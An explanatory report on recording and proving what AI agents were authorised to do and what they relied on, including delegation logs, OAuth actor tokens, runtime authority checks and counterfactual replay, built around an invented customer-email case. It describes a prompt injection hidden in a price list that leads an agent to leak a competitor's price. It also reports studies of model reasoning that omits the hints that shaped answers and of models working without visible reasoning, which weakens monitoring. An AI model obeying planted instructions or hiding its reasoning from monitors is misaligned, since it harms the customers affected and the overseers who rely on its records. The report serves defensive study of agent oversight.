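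### The Common Information Model

Mishra and Sharad call their remedy the Common Information Model. It combines a format for event records with a gateway, a layer of software between agents and their tools. In their design the gateway records tool calls but does not block them. For each call, it does the following:

1. It intercepts the request and notes the tool, the operation and the outcome.
2. It creates or checks a delegation identifier, tied to an authenticated person or service, and links it to a parent delegation if there is one.
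3. It translates the tool's own name for the operation into a standard verb, such as "read", "write", "share" or "invoke".
4. It sends the finished record to the company's log system.

If the delegation is missing, the gateway marks it as unknown instead of leaving the field blank. Agents can add their own labels, but the gateway's information takes precedence if the two conflict. The gateway doesn't need the model's instructions or the contents of files and messages.

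The table below shows invented records for a version of the Harrow run in which the agent hands the email to a sub-agent.

| Tool call | `delegation_id` | `delegation_parent_id` | `principal.user_id` | `agent.agent_id` | `action.semantic` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Harrow's contract | del_A | none | alice | office-assistant | read |
| Open the price list | del_B | none | bob | office-assistant | read |
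| Change the discount | del_A | none | alice | office-assistant | write |
| Send the email | del_C | del_A | alice | mail-assistant | share |

The parent field allows an investigator to ask for everything that happened under a delegation d, including delegations that derive from it:

Events(d) = {e : (d′, e) ∈ R_auth for some d′ in {d} ∪ Descendants(d)}

For del_A, this returns the contract, the discount and the email. The result does not depend on whether the sub-agent's actions appear in the same trace.

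The table applies only if the company's software kept the two requests apart. In the original run it did not, and a single model call led to both the discount change and the email. A gateway could record that the session held del_A and del_B, but it could not observe which one the email served. The agent could label the email, but Mishra and Sharad treat such labels as untrusted hints. It would be safest for the gateway to mark the delegation as unknown. To get the records in the table, the company would have to run Alice's and Bob's requests in separate sessions from the start.

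The company also has to decide what counts as one delegation. If it issued a single standing grant when it connected the agent to the mail system, every email would carry the same identifier, which would not help show whether the agent acted under Alice's authority or Bob's.

A correct identifier does not show that the person wanted the action or that the grant allowed it. In one of Mishra and Sharad's examples, a user asks an agent to summarise the fourth quarter's sales. The agent reads the sales figures and searches the customer database, then opens a table of employees' pay and shares a breakdown in a widely read Slack channel. All four actions carry the same delegation identifier, and they would still carry it if hidden instructions in a document had caused the last two. Whether the grant covered them depends on its terms, any approvals and whether someone had revoked it.

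In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) argues that a system should be able to reconstruct who started the work and with what authority, how agents delegated it, which data each agent accessed, and which results an agent combined into the final output. The Common Information Model has fields that bear on the first three, but none for how results were combined. Like any gateway, it also records nothing about actions that bypass it.

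### How well did the model perform?

Mishra and Sharad tested the model mainly on synthetic data, with 10,000 simulated users and 100,000 simulated agents. They ran three kinds of workflow 3,000 times each. In one, an agent read from several tools in parallel and then combined the results. In another, agents created sub-agents and passed authority to them. In the third, agents retried failed steps and changed course. Between 60% and 80% of events had trace identifiers.

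They compared the model with three ways of grouping events when no delegation identifier is available:

- **Trace only** groups events by trace ID, or by session or task if the trace ID is missing.
- **Time window** groups events that occur close together. The researchers tried windows of 5 seconds, 30 seconds and 2 minutes and reported the best.
- **Hybrid** starts with traces and sessions, then merges groups that are close in time and share a user, agent and tool. Mishra and Sharad consider it the strongest of the three and close to current practice in security teams.

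One measure was recall, the share of a delegation's events that a method found. If E\*(d) is the true set of events under delegation d and Ê(d) is the set that the method returned:

recall(d) = |E\*(d) ∩ Ê(d)| / |E\*(d)|

The other measure was ambiguity, the number of groupings that fit the telemetry. The best possible score on either is 1.

| Workflow | Measure | Trace only | Time window | Hybrid |
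|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | Median ambiguity | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| Parallel reads | Recall: median (5th percentile) | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Sub-agents | Median ambiguity | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| Sub-agents | Recall: median (5th percentile) | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Retries | Median ambiguity | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |
| Retries | Recall: median (5th percentile) | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

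These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text instead attributes the ambiguity of 10,856 to the trace-only method and the recall of 0.79 to the hybrid.

The clearest result is that grouping events by trace found only about 5% of a typical delegation's events in the parallel-read and retry workflows. It found so few because a typical delegation was spread over 35 causally separate groups of events in the parallel workflow and 55 in the retry workflow. These numbers depend on the simulation's design, so they do not show how often real delegations break up this way.

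The sub-agent workflow was meant to test delegations that fragment across separate systems, but the simulation produced one connected trace for each delegation, which is why the trace-only method had a median recall of 1. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that this was a coincidence of the setup. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about fragmented delegations, where their model's links between delegations should be most useful.

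The ambiguity scores are hard to interpret. The trace-only method scored 1, the best possible score, on parallel reads while missing 94% of a typical delegation's events, so a low score does not mean that a method is right. The scores also cannot be the number of assignments in the proof, because each simulated delegation had at least 20 events, and 20 events allow more than a million assignments.

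High recall can also be misleading, because a search that returned every event in the company would have a recall of 1. The hybrid method found all the right events at both the median and the 5th percentile, but the paper does not report its precision, the share of returned events that belonged to the delegation. In a dispute, a method with perfect recall and poor precision could attribute Bob's email to Alice.

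The Common Information Model scored 1 on both measures. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that this result holds by construction, and only for events that pass through the gateway. The gateway both attached the delegation identifiers and recorded the correct answers. In the simulation, each tool call had an 80% chance of going through the gateway, so recall over all calls would have been roughly 0.8.

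The researchers also counted the steps an analyst would need to write a query, such as joining logs from different tools or matching user identities. They counted 5 to 14 steps without the model and 1 to 3 with it, using their own query plans rather than observing analysts. The queries took about as long to run either way.

To measure the overhead, they ran a small system with real tool calls and recorded about 70,000 events. The model added 247 bytes to each event, an increase of 72%. The gateway's extra delay was 0.01 milliseconds at the median and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. They expect higher overheads in production. The extra storage could become noticeable for a very large company. At the top of the range they simulated, 2 million delegations a day with 500 events each, it would come to about 247 gigabytes a day.

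Mishra and Sharad's experiment did not test their model against a plain delegation identifier sent as ordinary metadata, which they name as a natural competitor. If every component passed the identifier on unchanged, it would group the events just as well as their model. A more informative experiment would drop some identifiers, forge others and let sub-agents create their own, then count how many actions each approach attributed to the wrong person.

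## What must be recorded to prove that an action was authorised?

A delegation identifier can connect the Harrow email to a grant from Alice, but the grant may not have allowed the email, or may have ended before 09:02. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) argues that neither a proven identity nor a delegation is enough to establish that a particular request was authorised. Authorisation can also depend on the resource, the circumstances, the time and the version of the policy in force.

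### The parts of a grant

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a credential that a person issues to one agent, with a list of permissions and a time interval from t₁ to t₂. The credential expires at t₂, and the person can revoke it earlier. A request q from agent a at time t falls under such a grant if:

a = recipient, q ∈ scope, t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂, and nobody revoked the grant before t.

Whoever gave the permission must also have been entitled to give it. If agents passed it on, each grant must meet the same conditions. Each row below describes an invented version of the Harrow run with one fault. The trace would show the same successful steps in all of them.

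| Part of the grant | Fault | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | Alice let the agent open the price list, but only finance staff such as Bob may do so | The company's rules on who may grant what |
| Recipient | Alice's grant named a different agent that uses the same mail account | The identity of the program behind the account |
| Scope | Alice's grant covered drafting emails, not sending them | The terms of the grant |
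| Start | Alice approved the email at 09:05, after it had left | The time of approval, from a system the agent does not control |
| Expiry | Bob's grant ended at 09:00, but the file server did not check | The end time of the grant |
| Revocation | Bob withdrew his grant at 09:01 | A log of revocations |
| Onward delegation | The agent passed Alice's grant to a sub-agent, which the grant did not allow | A record of each handover and of the right to make it |

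A gap in the last row affects everything after it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a formal result showing that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the verification of every agent after it.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

South and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that before an outside party deals with an agent, it should be able to verify that the agent is an AI, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the specific actions. They note that this need not differ much from how a calendar app gets access to someone's calendar today.

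That access usually relies on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets software use part of a person's account without the person's password. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how to apply it to agents. For the Harrow email it would work like this:

1. The agent sends Alice to the company's authorisation server, which issues permissions.
2. Alice signs in there and approves the access that the agent has requested.
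3. The server gives the agent a code.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The agent presents the token to the mail server, which decides whether to accept the request.

The token names Alice as the subject (`sub`) and the agent as the client (`client_id`). However, several agents may share one client registration, in which case the client field does not identify the one that acted. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, therefore adds an actor field, `act`. An invented token for a sub-agent might contain:

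```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "client_id": "company-agents",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-assistant",
    "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" }
  },
  "aud": "mail-server",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "exp": "09:10"
}
```

The outer actor is the agent that presents the token, and the inner one is the agent that handed over the work. If the signature is valid, the token is good evidence that the authorisation server let the mail assistant send email for Alice until 09:10. It does not show that Alice's request called for this email, since `mail.send` covers any email. McGuinness also leaves each organisation to decide whether a given agent may act for a given person. A companion draft on the IETF's site would have each agent in the chain sign its own step, so that an investigator would not have to rely only on the server's account of the chain. (The IETF is the Internet Engineering Task Force.)

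Tokens also make poor long-term evidence. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that servers log a token's identifier or hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) instead of the token itself, because a thief could use a token found in a log. An investigator then needs the authorisation server's own records to learn what the token allowed. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, points out that this process leaves no durable signed record of the decision to allow an action. Munoz, whose company sells software of this kind, proposes one. The issuer signs a hash of the request before it goes out, and a later record holds a hash of what the software sent. If the hashes match, the agent sent the request that the issuer had authorised. But the existing implementation does not fill in the field for the person the agent acted for, so it could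 prove that the company's system authorised the Harrow email, but not whether it did so for Alice or Bob.

All of these drafts are works in progress. The IETF's working group on identity for software adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version in September 2026. This is the version whose minimum audit fields Zhao found to omit arguments such as the recipient. McGuinness's draft was due to expire on 1 November. An earlier draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* by Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025), would have asked the user to consent to a named agent, but it expired in February 2026.

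### When a permission ends

Suppose Alice withdraws her grant at 09:01, while the agent still holds a token that expires at 09:10. A mail server that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will accept the agent's email at 09:02. If the server also checks every token with the authorisation server, it will detect the withdrawal, but each email then needs an extra request.

Kasselman and colleagues also describe notices that tell servers when someone has revoked a permission. They require a server to stop using a token once it receives such a notice. For a server that checks tokens itself, the longest a revoked token can keep working is therefore:

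min(time left until the token expires, time until the notice arrives)

If the notice took three minutes, the server would accept the token until 09:04. To judge the email fairly, the company would need the time of the revocation and the time the notice reached the mail server. It might then find that the agent no longer had Alice's permission but that the mail server had followed its rules.

Revocation is more complicated when agents share sub-agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes VERA, a system that can revoke a single link in a chain of delegations. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path to it remains valid. If Alice and Bob had both delegated work to the mail assistant, it could still send email for Bob after Alice withdrew her delegation. The company would therefore need to know which path the mail assistant had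 used, as well as that it had valid access at 09:02.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends that revocation invalidate active credentials and also stop pending automated actions. Otherwise, an email the agent had queued for a retry might go out after Alice withdrew her permission.

### The email case

The lost server log example comes from a longer teaching case by Zhao, which uses invented records. In the case, a company says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company.

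The claim must first be made precise enough to check. The rewritten claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the company in March. Each email must fall under a grant that a signed-in person approved on the authorisation server before the email was sent. The grant must name the recipient and contain a hash of the attachment. The three records come from different systems: the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

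Zhao begins with only the configuration, which lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. The claim is undecidable at this stage, because settings show what the agent could do and not what it did. Four emails then test the claim:

| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | A user approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment | Complies |
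| tx-23 | Shows a confirmation in the chat, but no grant | Complete, with no grant for this email | Violates the policy |
| tx-31 | Names no grant | Lost for that hour | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Undecidable |

For tx-19, the server logged the approval four seconds before the gateway logged the delivery, and the gateway independently computed the attachment's hash. The three records are consistent, but they support the claim only for this email, not for all of March.

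The agent's log and the gateway both show the email tx-23. A complete log of grants would contain any grant that covered it, and there is none, so the agent broke the policy. This one email disproves the claim for the whole month. The lack of a recorded grant proves nothing for tx-31, the email with the lost log.

In the last case, the agent's log has valid signatures and lists three emails, but the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent might have sent the fourth by a route that its log did not cover, the log might have lost the entry, or a person might have used the account. The policy applies only to the agent's emails, so the auditor cannot call the fourth email a violation without knowing who sent it. The auditor might have been able to find out if the gateway had recorded which program connected to it.

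### Why a click on "confirm" need not be an authorisation

In tx-23 the user may have clicked "confirm" and meant to send the email. But the only evidence of the click comes from the agent's interface, which is part of the system under investigation. Kasselman and colleagues write that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and require software to tie them to a grant from the authorisation server. The server could, for example, send a request to the user's phone, so that the approval does not pass through the agent. They admit that the protocol they suggest for this does not fit well with mid-task confirmations.

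A click may also approve only part of an action. If the Harrow agent had asked Alice "Send the renewal email?" and written the text afterwards, her click could not have approved the disclosure of Kestrel's price. Zhao proves that if a policy requires a person to approve certain details, and the independent records omit any of them, no reliable method can confirm that every action had approval. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol already uses a hash to bind the user's signed permission to the contents of the transaction.

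Even a click on the exact text may not be enough, because Alice may have had no right to disclose Kestrel's price.

The verdict on tx-23 also depends on the company's policy. If the policy accepted a confirmation in the chat, the same email might comply, although the evidence would still come from the agent's log. A formal grant is better evidence that someone approved the action, but it can't show what that person understood or whether they checked it carefully. Zhao suggests letting people approve a defined batch of emails at once, because they may start approving without thinking if they are asked about every email.

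### Checking authority when the action runs

Several designs from 2026 check an agent's authority immediately before each action and save the result as evidence. A later audit cannot stop an email that has already been sent, and the facts that determined the agent's authority may have changed by the time it happens.

Fernandez (2026), in *Reconstructive Authority Model*, argues that an agent should not keep authority from an earlier approval. Software should work it out again from current facts each time. The follow-up *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) gives the check three possible results:

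- **Execute** if the software has the facts it needs and they permit the action.
- **Deny** if it has the facts and they forbid the action.
- **Halt** if a necessary fact is missing or too uncertain.

Fernandez's example is a bank transfer that depends on the account's status, a limit and a risk indicator. The software accepts an uncertainty of up to 0.2. If the uncertainty about the risk indicator is 0.1 and the other facts are in order, the transfer goes ahead. If the amount is over the limit, the software denies it. If the uncertainty is 0.35, the software halts, looks for better information and tries again. For each attempt, it records which facts were needed and why, how uncertain they were and what the decision was. An investigator could therefore distinguish a transfer that was denied from one that was halted because the information was too uncertain.

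*Faramesh*, by Fatmi (2026), concentrates on making the check hard to avoid:

1. The software converts a proposed action into a standard form and computes its hash.
2. It compares the action with the policy and the current state of the system, and then allows it, denies it or refers it to a person.
3. It records the decision with the action's hash, the policy version and a hash of the system's state.
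4. It issues a signed permission for that action only.
5. The tool runs only if it receives a permission that matches the action.

With this design, a permission for one email would not work for another. Fatmi tested it on a single computer, where the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds. The software denied or deferred the action in all 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency stop. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. The reported "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation is harder to reconcile with this, because by the paper's definition it means that about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permission. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test.

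*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) adds independent reviewers. For each action, the software writes a structured case containing the relevant facts, the policy, the risk and the limit of what the agent may do. Several reviewers, most of them automated, examine the same case. If enough approve, the system issues a temporary credential for that action and records the case, votes, credential and outcome together. The paper treats missing evidence as a failure of authorisation, not just a gap in the logs.

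He and Yu tested the design on 10,000 synthetic changes to cloud systems, of which 2,400 were unsafe. It blocked every unsafe change or referred it for further review, while a simple policy check let 336 through. Auditors could reconstruct the authorisation in 9,991 cases, compared with 2,300 using standard audit logs. The average decision took 58 milliseconds. He and Yu built the system, chose the faults and wrote the policies, so the results mainly show that the software enforced its own rules. They warn that the system could accurately record a decision based on outdated facts.

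### What does halting cost?

Fernandez also ran a simulation in which the new model never executed an invalid action. When only a tenth of the relevant state was provable, 42% of the actions that a conventional system executed were invalid. The simulation counted actions with unknown facts as invalid, so a system that executed such actions was bound to do badly. The new model never halted a valid action, but only because Fernandez gave it exactly the facts that determined the right answer. Fernandez expects some unnecessary halts in practice.

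The model's main weakness is that it can halt only when it detects that a fact is missing. If nobody had specified that disclosing another customer's price matters, it would detect no gap and allow the Harrow email. Fernandez's claim that it prevents invalid actions unconditionally is therefore too strong.

The number of halts depends on how many facts a check needs. If it needs n facts and each is independently available with probability p:

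P(halt) = 1 − pⁿ

He and Yu's software looked up nine pieces of information for a typical decision. If each lookup worked 99.9% of the time and any failure halted the action, about 9 in 1,000 actions would halt. At 99%, about 86 would. Most of those halts might only delay an email, but some could stop an agent from repairing a failing system. He and Yu allow different approval rules in emergencies, but still require a narrow credential, a record and a later review. They recommend the full process only for high-stakes actions.

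This division seems sensible. The company can't take back Kestrel's price once Harrow has read it, so it is worth delaying an email when the agent's authority is unclear. If the company keeps a record of the old discount, it could let the agent change the discount and review the change later. It would still need to audit the emails, because a check at the time of action can't detect that the policy it applies is wrong or that an agent has found a way around it. The mail gateway's separate list of deliveries could reveal such a workaround.

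### Authorised but not intended

Suppose the price list contained a prompt injection, a hidden line telling any agent that read it to quote Kestrel's price to other customers. The agent might obey and email the price to Harrow, using a valid token from Alice. Her grant would cover the email if it allowed the agent to write to Harrow about the renewal, even though she never wanted it to disclose the price. The records of her approval, the token and the check could be the same as if the agent had quoted the price by mistake.

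Fatmi says that *Faramesh* does not cover whether an agent's intentions are correct, and He and Yu write that their system does not solve prompt injection. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials. This makes it harder to steal a token through hidden text, but such text can still lead the agent to use one.

Narrower grants would limit the damage. The policy in Zhao's case requires a grant that names the recipient and the attachment, so hidden text could not redirect the email to a stranger or swap the file without breaking the policy. The policy would not prevent the Harrow leak, because it does not cover the text of the email. Alice could also approve the final text, but she would have to notice that one of the prices belonged to Kestrel.

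An action can also be intended but unauthorised, as tx-23 may have been. To find out whether the hidden line caused the Harrow email, the company would need evidence of what the agent relied on when it wrote the text.

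## Can a record show what an agent, or the people using it, relied on?

With content capture on, a trace can show that the price list, including the hidden line, was in the model's input when it wrote the email to Harrow. The trace can't show that the file affected the email, because the agent might have written the same email without it.

Suppose the agent's software also adds notes from earlier days to the model's input. One note, from work for Kestrel, reads "agreed price £42 per seat" and does not name the customer. The price list gives £42 for Kestrel and £48 for Harrow. The email tells Harrow's buyer that Harrow pays £42 per seat, "as in our price list". Here the agent took the figure from its notes, but an investigator would not know that at the start.

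Wang and colleagues define nine relations between the items and steps in an agent's run. Six of them matter here:

| Relation | When it holds | In the Harrow case |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The software running the agent supplied an item to a step | The model's input contained the contract, the price list and the notes |
| Support | The item's content, taken as true, justifies a claim to a standard fixed in advance | The price list supports "Kestrel pays £42" but not "Harrow pays £42" |
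| Contradict | Two contents cannot both be true of the same time | The price list contradicts the email |
| Derive | One text came from copying, summarising or otherwise transforming another | The £42 in the email came from the notes |
| Depend on | A step would have gone differently if the item had been absent or different | Without the notes, the agent would have quoted £48 |
| Trigger | An event caused a step to happen at all | Alice's request caused the agent to send an email |

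The agent had the price list in its context and cited it in the email, but the list did not change what the agent wrote. The sentence that cites the list even contradicts it.

The relations also need different evidence. Software can log use directly. To judge support or contradiction, someone has to compare the two texts, but they don't need to know how the agent ran. An investigator can often infer derivation from matching content, but not here, because £42 appears in both the notes and the price list. Software can log a trigger when the software itself starts the step, such as an automatic retry after an error, but not when the model chose to act. An investigator always has to infer dependence.

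A citation is weaker evidence than any of these. Wang and colleagues class it as a declared link, because the agent may cite a passage it did not use.

### Running the step again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. If someone claims that an agent acted because of something in its history, they want that person to run the agent again from the same saved state with only that part of the history changed. For the Harrow email, the procedure would be:

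1. Restore the state just before the model wrote the email, including its instructions, the two requests, the files, the notes and the model's settings.
2. Replace the mail system with a stand-in, so that the reruns send nothing.
3. Run the step many times with the input unchanged, to learn how often the agent quotes Kestrel's price anyway.
4. Change one input and run the step the same number of times.
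5. Compare how often Kestrel's price appears.

In step 4, swapping the price list for a harmless file of the same length is better than deleting it, because a shorter input might itself change the agent's behaviour. To test for a prompt injection, the company would replace only the hidden line.

The repetition is necessary because language models choose their words partly at random. These invented results are for 100 runs of each version:

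| Input | Runs that quoted Kestrel's price | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 | |
| Price list replaced | 58 | −2 points (−16 to +12) |
| Notes replaced | 8 | −52 points (−63 to −41) |
| Both replaced | 0 | −60 points (−70 to −50) |

Without the notes, the agent quoted the price in only 8 runs, so at most 8 of the original 60 quotes would have happened anyway, and at least 52 (87%) depended on the notes. If the disputed run was like the reruns, and leaving sampling error aside, there is at least an 87% chance that the email to Harrow also depended on them. The reruns can give only a probability because they show how the agent tends to behave and can't establish what it did that morning.

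The result for the price list is less certain. The interval includes both zero and a fall of 16 points, so the company could not say that the list had no effect. It would need roughly 740 runs of each version to narrow the interval to about 5 points either way.

The last two rows show why testing one input at a time can mislead. When the notes were missing, the agent sometimes took the price from the list instead. If it had always done so, replacing either source alone would have changed nothing, and a careless investigator might have concluded that the agent relied on neither.

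*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source tool that reruns an agent from a chosen step and reports how often each outcome occurs, with confidence intervals. When several steps combine to cause a failure, the tool divides the credit among them using the Shapley value, a game-theory method that averages each step's contribution over different combinations of the other steps. In a synthetic test where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the correct total of 0.91. Shah validated the tool only on synthetic cases with known answers, and the demonstrations used mocked tools.

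Replay can also test whether the source of a statement matters. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. The rate of explicit correction rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. An agent may therefore be less likely to question a wrong price when it appears in the agent's own reasoning.

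### What defeats a replay

To rerun a decision, the company first needs the original input. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave it out, and the agent may have rewritten its notes since. Documents may have changed too, a rebuilt search index may return different passages for the same query, and a tool that reads live prices will return today's. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) recommends recording the external data each tool read and when it read it. Without that record, the rerun may use different data, so its result can't be fairly compared with the original. These conditions are demanding, and the traces that researchers have scored so far did not meet them.

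The model may also have changed. Many companies use a model that another firm hosts and may update or withdraw. Even an unchanged hosted model may answer the same request differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same random seed, a number meant to fix the model's random choices. None of four comparable calls reproduced the original answer, whereas a model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34. The sample was small, and the hosting service may have ignored the seed.

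Turning off random word choice does not necessarily make a model's answers repeatable. Mahale cites a test in which a model was given the same prompt 1,000 times, with the randomness setting at zero, and produced 80 different answers. The calculations varied with how many requests the server was processing together. When the testers used software designed to remove that effect, all the answers were identical.

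For a comparison like the one in the table, the reruns only need to produce each outcome as often as the original system would have, even if the wording differs. Random variation is therefore tolerable if there are enough runs. But if the model has been updated, no number of runs of the new one will show how the old one behaved.

Saved states can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in a test environment where tools failed at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed script instead of a language model. The hashes of the restored states matched those of the saved ones, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed, and saving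 that position removed every difference.

Five copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, so a check that compared only copies would have missed the problem. An investigator has to compare a restored copy with the original run, or with a run rebuilt from the beginning. However, the final score was the same in every condition, and the experiment did not test whether such differences would change a language model's behaviour.

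### Which step made the difference?

An investigator may want to know which step caused the wrong price, as well as which document did. Mahale uses a small invented system to show that the answer depends on how the replay handles randomness.

The system has four steps. Step 2 retrieves a value, a, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 4 acts on it and produces b, which equals a with probability 0.9 and is the opposite otherwise. Steps 1 and 3 have no influence on the result, y:

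y = 0.5a + 0.5b

In the original run, a and b were both 1, so y was 1. The table shows how much y changes on average when a replay reruns one step with a new random draw. In the first column, all later steps also use new draws, and in the second they reuse the draws from the original run.

| Step | Later steps choose afresh | Later steps reuse the original draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no influence) | −0.50 | 0 |
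| 2 (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 (action) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Step 1 does nothing, but it seems as important as the retrieval in the first column because a rerun from step 1 also repeats the retrieval, which may then return a different value. Reusing the original draws removes this error.

In about one run in ten, step 4 produces the opposite of what step 2 retrieved. With the same draws, step 4 will do so again whatever the retrieval returns, so y = 0.5a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5. The retrieval appears to have no effect because it affects y by two routes that cancel out. A measured effect of zero therefore does not prove that a step did nothing. Something similar could happen in the Harrow case if the price list made the agent more likely to quote a price and also more likely to check it.

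Shah's tool handles the first problem differently. It identifies the last step at which a fresh choice would still have changed the outcome. When Mahale compared the two methods on 60 runs of the invented system, they identified different steps in 52. Shah's rule always chose the action, while Mahale's measure usually chose the retrieval. Mahale does not treat this as an error in either method, because Shah's finds where the outcome became inevitable and Mahale's finds which step made the difference. In the Harrow case, Shah's might point to the model call that wrote the email, and Mahale's to the step that loaded the notes. Anyone reporting "the cause" should therefore specify which of these they mean.

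Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether ordinary telemetry shows which steps mattered. It would rank the steps in real decisions by how long they took, how much text they produced and whether they were the final action, then compare these rankings with one based on replay. The main prediction is that the telemetry rankings would favour recent and wordy steps even after allowing for their true effects. Mahale did not run the experiment because no live system that makes regulated decisions was available. A poor match would not be very surprising, since there is little reason to expect the slowest step to be the most influential, but it would matter if investigators use such rankings to decide where to look.

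The paper's most practical part is a list of twelve requirements for records. To hold randomness fixed, the software has to derive each random choice from a stored key that depends only on the run, the step and the repetition. Mahale writes that this takes no extra work if it is designed in from the start but can't be added later. The record also needs the model's version, details of the hardware and software that ran it, and a note of which tools have irreversible effects. Mahale writes that most monitoring tools already meet the first four requirements, which cover the order and content of the steps. OpenTelemetry's default settings do not meet them. No company has yet tried to meet the full list.

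### Links that software infers from logs

Replays take a lot of compute, and a long run may contain hundreds of inputs to test. Two tools from 2026 are designed to narrow down those inputs by turning a log into a graph that shows which earlier items each item came from.

*AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of tool calls using three kinds of link, which stay distinguishable. It first looks for exact matches, linking two calls when the later one includes a file name, web address or other identifier that the earlier one returned. It then collects weaker matches, such as shared values or search terms, as candidate links. Finally, a language model proposes changes to the graph, and AGENTTRAILS rejects any that break the order of events or refer to items that do not exist.

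*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that runs alongside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The tool copies the session's transcript unchanged and sorts it into records by fixed rules. A language model then groups the records into tasks and adds links such as "uses", "checked by" and "supports", so that a reviewer can trace a claim back to the evidence.

| | AgentTrails | LEDGER |
|---|---|---|
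| Recorded | Tool calls, their arguments and their responses | Messages, tool calls, results and the original transcript |
| Inferred by fixed rules | Links based on matching identifiers | Pairs of tool calls and results |
| Inferred by looser matching or a model | Links based on shared values or meaning, and the model's changes | Most groupings, and all links between evidence and claims |
| Evidence so far | Example uses, and 10 traces in which people marked 234 links, with no accuracy figures yet | Two case studies |

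In the Harrow case, AgentTrails could propose a link from the price list to the email because both contain £42. If the log included the notes, AgentTrails could propose a second link because they also contain £42. Even an exact match shows only that an identifier appeared in two places, and a matching file name might have come from Alice's request. A "supports" link in LEDGER would be a language model's judgement that the list justifies the email, and the model might miss that the £42 belongs to Kestrel.

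Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred part of the graph can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", and they keep the original records one click away. They have not measured whether the tool would draw the same graph twice, or whether it helps reviewers find more errors. The graph was useful in one of their case studies, where an agent adding a feature to a software library reported one passing test run. The graph showed that the agent had found a problem after its first successful tests and added a fix with a separate test. A reviewer could therefore see which test covered which part of the code.

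Neither tool reruns the agent, so their links cannot establish dependence. An investigator can use those links to choose which inputs to replace in a replay.

### The agent's own account

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the company had saved that text, it might include "Harrow's agreed price is £42, according to my notes". This would be useful evidence, because the written reasoning can drive the action. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this with two small open models that had to move an unlocked file. The researchers made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one file started locked, then gave the agent the reasoning written for the other prompt. The swap changed which files the agent moved.

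But a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. In the usual test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, find the cases where the hint changed the model's answer and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or suggested that the user favoured an answer (53.9%).

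The exact rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A company that saves only the agent's final message may therefore lose most of this evidence.

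These tests used exam questions rather than office tasks, and newer models may behave differently. The results still suggest that the company should test the notes first if the agent's reasoning mentions them, and should not rule them out if it doesn't.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on British government tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the researchers behind the tests, concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening.

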